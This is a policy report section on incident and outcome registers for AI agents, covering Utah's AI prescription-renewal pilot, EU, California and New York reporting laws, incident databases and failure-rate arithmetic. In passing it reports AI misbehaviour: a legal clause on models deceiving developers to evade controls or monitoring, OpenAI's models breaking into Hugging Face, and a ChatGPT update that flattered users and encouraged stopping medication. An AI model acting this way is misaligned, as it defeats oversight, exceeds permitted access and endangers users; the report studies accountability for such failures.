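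In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter of objection, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board argued it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The office refused to suspend the pilot, citing the physicians' review and the regular reports. It has since begun discussing new proposals with a working group from the board.

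### Whether agreement with a physician is an outcome

The outcome that matters in a prescription renewal is whether the medicine keeps working without causing harm. A physician who agrees with the agent is predicting that outcome on the day of the request. Agreement is therefore a proxy, but it is more informative than a customer's silence because a trained person has at least looked at the case.

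High agreement can be easy to achieve when most requests are routine. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals and physicians would refuse 30 of them. An agent that approves everything agrees with the physicians 97% of the time, which is above a 95% threshold, but it misses every renewal it should have refused. Its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is zero. Utah's requirement to report acceptances and denials separately would reveal the problem, because the agent would have no denials to report. Some of its errors would also violate the rule against missed hard stops.

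The physician and the agent may also make the same mistake. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, both may approve a drug that is no longer safe. Blind review, as suggested for the bank's calls, would keep the agent's recommendation from swaying the physician, but it wouldn't supply the missing information. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require that Doctronic have access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

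Disagreement with a clinician isn't always the agent's error, either. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent care visits. Its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the system's in 36.1%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and the visits weren't prescription renewals, so the 99.2% is weak evidence about the service Utah approved.

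Utah planned to judge the pilot partly by whether patients got their medicine on time and kept taking it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. After three months, however, the office had no robust evidence of benefits and had put off most of these outcome measures until later phases. Starting with safety makes sense, but early patients are the easiest to follow because there are few of them and a physician has seen every case.

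Utah could ask a sample of those patients for permission to check their pharmacy and hospital records 90 days later, then compare their outcomes with those of similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs. This would pick up harm that patients didn't report to Doctronic, such as dizziness from a renewed drug that sent someone to a local clinic. For Nolla, someone could re-examine patients' skin after about three months, when a treatment has had time to work.

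## Incident and outcome registers for AI agents: laws and proposals

The reporting rules for driverless cars and for Utah's prescribing agents each cover one kind of system. The European Union, California and New York have passed broader AI laws that require companies to report incidents, but mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. If an agent fails to do its job, the company usually doesn't have to report it. A register, or central record of failures, could cover more of these cases. If it also recorded total usage, anyone could calculate a failure rate.

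### What the EU requires

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems used in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that tells shoppers where their parcels are would not. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

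The vendor of a high-risk system must report any serious incident under Article 73, in the European Commission's text of the Act. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, an incident is serious if it leads to any of four kinds of harm:

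- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The vendor must report an incident within 15 days of the vendor or its customer learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause without first telling the authority. This restriction is useful for agents because a vendor can replace a faulty version within hours.

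The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the incident reports.

Article 72, in the European Commission's text, comes closer to requiring a record of outcomes. It requires vendors of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. For a hiring agent, that could include how often it rejected qualified applicants. But the vendor writes the monitoring plan, and the data are used to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The article does not require a public success rate. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are poorly suited to agents.

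The European Commission's *Article 12* says high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The customer has the same minimum under Article 26, according to the European Commission's summary. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and the companies will at first judge that for themselves. Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant in January, and in September a journalist finds that it turned down nearly everyone over 50. By then both companies may have deleted the log of how it ranked the applicant.

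Little of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment to the Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including the logging duties. Customers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

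### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A company that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model is outside both laws. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
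- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

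| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Article 73 requires no publication |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
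| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | Yearly report by a state office |

California's 24-hour reports go to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These definitions may exclude even a dramatic failure. The clause on loss of control would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models unless someone was physically hurt. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to report the break-in only if another clause covered it, and OpenAI would decide that first.

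### Who decides that an event counts

The EU also relies on the vendor's judgement. Suppose an agent that ranks emergency calls puts a man with chest pain near the bottom of the queue, and he dies. The vendor has to report the death if it is reasonably likely that the agent contributed. But the vendor may conclude that an ambulance would have come too late anyway, and it has an interest in that conclusion.

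According to VDE, a German engineering association, the customer must report an incident to the vendor first and then to the authority. This is a partial check on the vendor, but a customer such as an ambulance service may not want an inquiry either, because it chose the agent. The US order on driverless cars leaves companies less room for judgement, because they must report a crash even before they have confirmed the facts.

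Ordinary failures rarely count as reportable incidents under these laws. A bank's agent that promises an $80 refund and never issues it has not caused serious harm to property, even if it does the same to 10,000 people. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These were clear failures, but the laws would not have required any vendor to report them.

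Some researchers want companies to report every incident, including near misses. The argument for this, set out by Sidhu and colleagues, is that harms too small to matter individually can be severe in total. But authorities would have many more reports to read and might overlook the serious ones.

### Why a count of news stories is not a failure rate

Public databases already cover a wider range of events than the laws do. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. It draws on news articles and public submissions, and has a leaderboard of the people who submit the most. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news coverage for reports of AI-related harm.

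These databases show what kinds of harm have occurred and make it harder for a company to deny that a problem exists. But they cannot show how often an agent fails, because

entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database.

Suppose two agents each handle a million tasks and fail once in every 1,000, so each has 1,000 failures. Journalists write about one in 100 failures by the famous agent and one in 1,000 by the obscure one. The famous agent then has ten entries and the other has one, although they are equally reliable.

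*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. That may be right, but the counts alone cannot establish it, because they also depend on how much people use AI and what share of failures journalists cover. If AI use tripled between 2023 and 2025 and journalists covered the same share of failures, the failure rate would have fallen by about a fifth. If journalists had lost interest in small failures, the rate might have risen.

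Williams and Scurrell note that the databases over-represent severe cases, large organisations and wealthy Western countries. They tend to miss small failures that don't make the news, such as an unpaid $80 refund. Many entries also don't describe malfunctions. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of an entry about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that was banned there. The complaint was about the police, and the software may have worked as designed.

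Researchers don't agree on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a database should record one incident or 500 when an agent makes the same mistake with 500 customers. One entry is enough for a list of known faults, but calculating how often the mistake occurs requires all 500.

### Collecting reports from individual users

In 2025, Dai and colleagues first proposed aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by an AI system can report bad experiences and someone combines the reports to look for patterns. Many similar reports suggest a fault in the system rather than bad luck.

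Dai and colleagues contrast two US reporting schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. It handles complaints one at a time, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing them together. The US vaccine safety system instead compares how often people report a side effect with how often it would normally occur. Analysis of its reports helped show that the increased risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

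A report about an AI system might contain a description of the problem, the conversation and some facts about the person involved, depending on what whoever collects the reports wants to find. A hospital that collects clinicians' reports about software for writing medical notes might group them by type of error, and could learn that the software often makes mistakes about medicines that patients have to take on a schedule.

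An organiser can use a statistical test to look for discrimination. Suppose one in five people who apply for a bank loan belongs to a minority group, but 12 of the first 30 complaints come from that group. If complaints were unrelated to group, 12 or more of the 30 would come from the minority group about 1% of the time. Repeating the test after every new complaint would produce more false alarms, so Dai and colleagues describe a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard to allow for repeated checking.

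The test also needs an assumption about who complains. If people in the minority group were twice as ready to complain as everyone else, the organiser should expect ten of the 30 complaints to come from them, and 12 would not be surprising. The organiser must therefore decide in advance how large a difference in readiness to complain is plausible.

The vendor, its customer or an outside body could run such a scheme and hold the reports. A vendor has the logs and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body can publish them, though it may know only what people tell it. For many business agents, the customer may be the best choice, since it can match reports to its own records and threaten not to renew the contract.

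Dai and colleagues leave open who would pay. Charitable foundations fund many outside audits, and projects often close when the money runs out. UberCheats, a tool for checking Uber drivers' pay, no longer exists. Dai and colleagues also have no complete solution to people manipulating the results. An organiser can verify a sample of the reports, or pay only for reports that turn out to be true, but some people will still try.

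People already report problems informally on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them excessively and had even encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affected a few hundred people and was tedious to explain would probably have gone unnoticed.

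### Working out why an agent failed

A report that a refund never arrived doesn't identify the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a tool that stopped working. Cognitive errors are mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking a message, misreading it, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good one incorrectly. The paper uses the term "cognitive" without assuming that agents think as people do.

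The bank's missing refund could have a cause in any of the three groups. The payment system may have been refusing requests because it had received too many, which is a contextual factor. The software around the model may have failed to pass on the error message, which is a system factor. Or the model may have received the message and treated it as a confirmation. The transcript would look the same in all three cases, because the agent told the caller that her refund was on its way.

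To tell them apart, an investigator needs three kinds of information: a log of each component's inputs and outputs, documents describing the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this in the incident report, including the exact version of the agent, a description of its tools and a log with private details removed. The developer and the customer would keep the rest and show it to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators might also get access to the same version of the model to re-create the failure.

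In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the bank's customer complained in the sixth week, Anthropic could already have deleted its copy. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent handles money or has access to someone's accounts, even if nobody has complained.

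Ezell and colleagues do not say who would pay for this. Storage would cost the developer and the customer money, and a regulator would have to hire investigators with skills that few regulators now have. The researchers acknowledge that developers have little incentive to share unflattering findings. They suggest that regulators set a standard for how companies analyse causes, so that a company can't blame the user every time. A company could still delete or edit a log. Re-creating the failure would help investigators detect some tampering, because an altered log might not reproduce the recorded result.

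### Monitoring modelled on drug safety

Regulators keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it, because trials are too short and too small to reveal every side effect. Williams and Scurrell propose similar monitoring for AI. They want outside evaluators to test each system with simulated users, have human experts try to provoke failures, and continuously monitor real use.

The monitoring would compare people with others at the same stage of life. Suppose the average conversation with a chatbot grows from 20 minutes to 25. That might be harmless if adults are using it for longer tasks. But if adults still average 20 minutes and teenagers, who are a fifth of users, have gone from 20 to 45, some of the teenagers may be becoming dependent on it. A single average for all users would hide most of that increase.

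Evaluators would also track how often people return, how hard they find it to stop and whether they see less of other people. They would raise an alarm based on how severe a problem is as well as how many cases there are, and would notify the company, its industry regulator and the national cybersecurity agency. The proposal focuses on harm to users, so a useless but harmless agent might get little attention.

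Williams and Scurrell insist that evaluators must not depend financially on the companies they assess, but they do not say who would pay instead. To prevent gaming, they propose accreditation, rotating evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. They also propose publishing coverage, meaning the share of risks on an agreed list for which evaluators have a test, a normal range and an alarm threshold. This would stop a company from claiming a full assessment after a few easy tests. However, coverage does not show whether the tests are any good, and Williams and Scurrell warn that audits can become a ritual.

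Evaluators would also need a steady supply of usage data, which for most agents only the vendor has. Medical regulators can refuse to approve a drug if its maker won't cooperate, but an AI vendor usually needs no approval. Only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release, according to research cited by Williams and Scurrell.

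### Joining reports to usage totals

Suppose a register holds 30 failure reports about agent A and ten about agent B. If it also records that A has handled a million tasks and B only 50,000, readers can work out that B's rate of reported failures is nearly seven times A's, at 200 per million tasks compared with 30.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. B handled about 5% of the tasks, so if both agents had the same reporting rate, B would account for about two of the 40 reports instead of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 20 to 43 reports per million tasks for A and 96 to 368 for B.

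The comparison may still be unfair if the agents do different work. Suppose B handles only refunds, while A mostly answers simple questions.

| Tasks | Number | Reports | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, refunds | 40,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Agent A, everything else | 960,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent A, total | 1,000,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent B, refunds | 50,000 | 10 | 200 |

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds should now prefer B. The register therefore needs totals for each type of task and each version of the agent, since a vendor may have fixed the fault in a later version.

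It also needs a fixed definition of a task. If A's vendor counted each refund or question as four tasks, it would have four million tasks and only 7.5 reports per million. Where the vendor charges by the task or the resolution, the register's operator could compare the total with the vendor's invoices, because a vendor that inflated both would be overcharging its customers.

The share of failures that users report can also differ between agents. Suppose A's users are members of the public who report one failure in 100, while B's are office workers who have a button for reporting problems and report one in five. A then has 3,000 failures in a million tasks, or 0.3%, and B has 50 in 50,000, or 0.1%. B fails a third as often as A, although it has nearly seven times as many reports per task.

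The only way to find out is to check a sample of tasks, including ones nobody complained about. If reviewers traced 10,000 random tasks for each agent, they would expect to find about 30 failures for A and 10 for B. At 15 minutes a task and $24 an hour, that would take 2,500 hours and cost about $60,000 per agent. A bank could do much of this work automatically by comparing promised refunds with its ledger. For an agent that fails four times in ten, a sample of 400 tasks is enough, and a register adds little to the estimate. Registers are most useful for failures so rare that a sample would miss them.

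### Under-reporting and false reports

Most people who have a bad experience with an agent will never report it, and no register can change that completely. A register can still show a sudden change in the rate of reports. If reports about an agent rise from 30 to 90 per million tasks in the week after an update, the update is a likely cause, provided that nothing else, such as a news story about the agent, made people more willing to report. Someone would have to check the reports before blaming the vendor.

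Automatic detection by the vendor would help, but it misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

False reports could easily distort the totals because the numbers are so small. A rival could raise A's total from 30 to 100 by filing 70 invented complaints. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifying number when they report a problem, so staff can find the log. A register could require a similar number and ask the vendor to confirm that the conversation happened. The vendor might falsely deny it, so the agent should give each user a receipt that the vendor cannot later deny issuing.

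Staff could then check all 100 reports against the logs, or a random sample if there were thousands. They should record which reports they reject and why. Otherwise whoever runs the register could protect a vendor by calling its critics' reports false, much as ShotSpotter decides which of its customers' complaints count as errors.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A log can contain a caller's bank details or medical history, and removing the name may not be enough to protect the caller. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that companies had tried to disguise. The public part of a register does not need these details and could show just the number of tasks and confirmed failures for each agent version and type of task, while only investigators saw the conversations. Counts for very small groups would need extra care, since reporting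 a single failure in a small town's benefits office might identify someone.

Vendors will object that usage totals reveal how much business they have. The register could publish the totals three months late or in broad bands, although bands would let readers calculate only an approximate rate. How an agent works is more sensitive, but investigators can examine that on the vendor's premises. Companies heavily redacted their accounts of driverless crashes, so they should not be able to decide alone what is secret.

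A small charge per task could fund the register, like the charge per resolution suggested earlier for audits. The charge would give vendors a reason to report fewer tasks, but doing so would make their failure rates look worse, which would partly offset that incentive.

### Vendors that report honestly

A vendor that looks hard for its own failures will find more of them. Suppose two vendors' agents each fail 100 times in the same number of tasks, but the first vendor reports 80 failures and the second reports 20. A table based on those reports would make the first vendor look four times as bad, although it was more honest, and its customers might leave for the second. The first vendor's reports could also become evidence in a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents.

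The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues cite as a model, takes confidential reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule for AI vendors could reduce fines for failures they reported promptly and raise them for failures they concealed. It should preserve injured people's right to compensation, or vendors could use reports to avoid paying for harm they caused.

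Confidentiality would not help a buyer who needs to compare named products. The register could instead publish each vendor's failure count with an estimate of the share of its failures that it reported. Reviewers would trace a random sample of tasks, find the failures and check how many the vendor had already reported. In the example, the share would be about 80% for the first vendor and 20% for the second. Dividing each vendor's failure count by its share gives about 100 failures for both, so the honest vendor would no longer look worse. The second vendor would have to explain why it had missed or withheld most of its failures.
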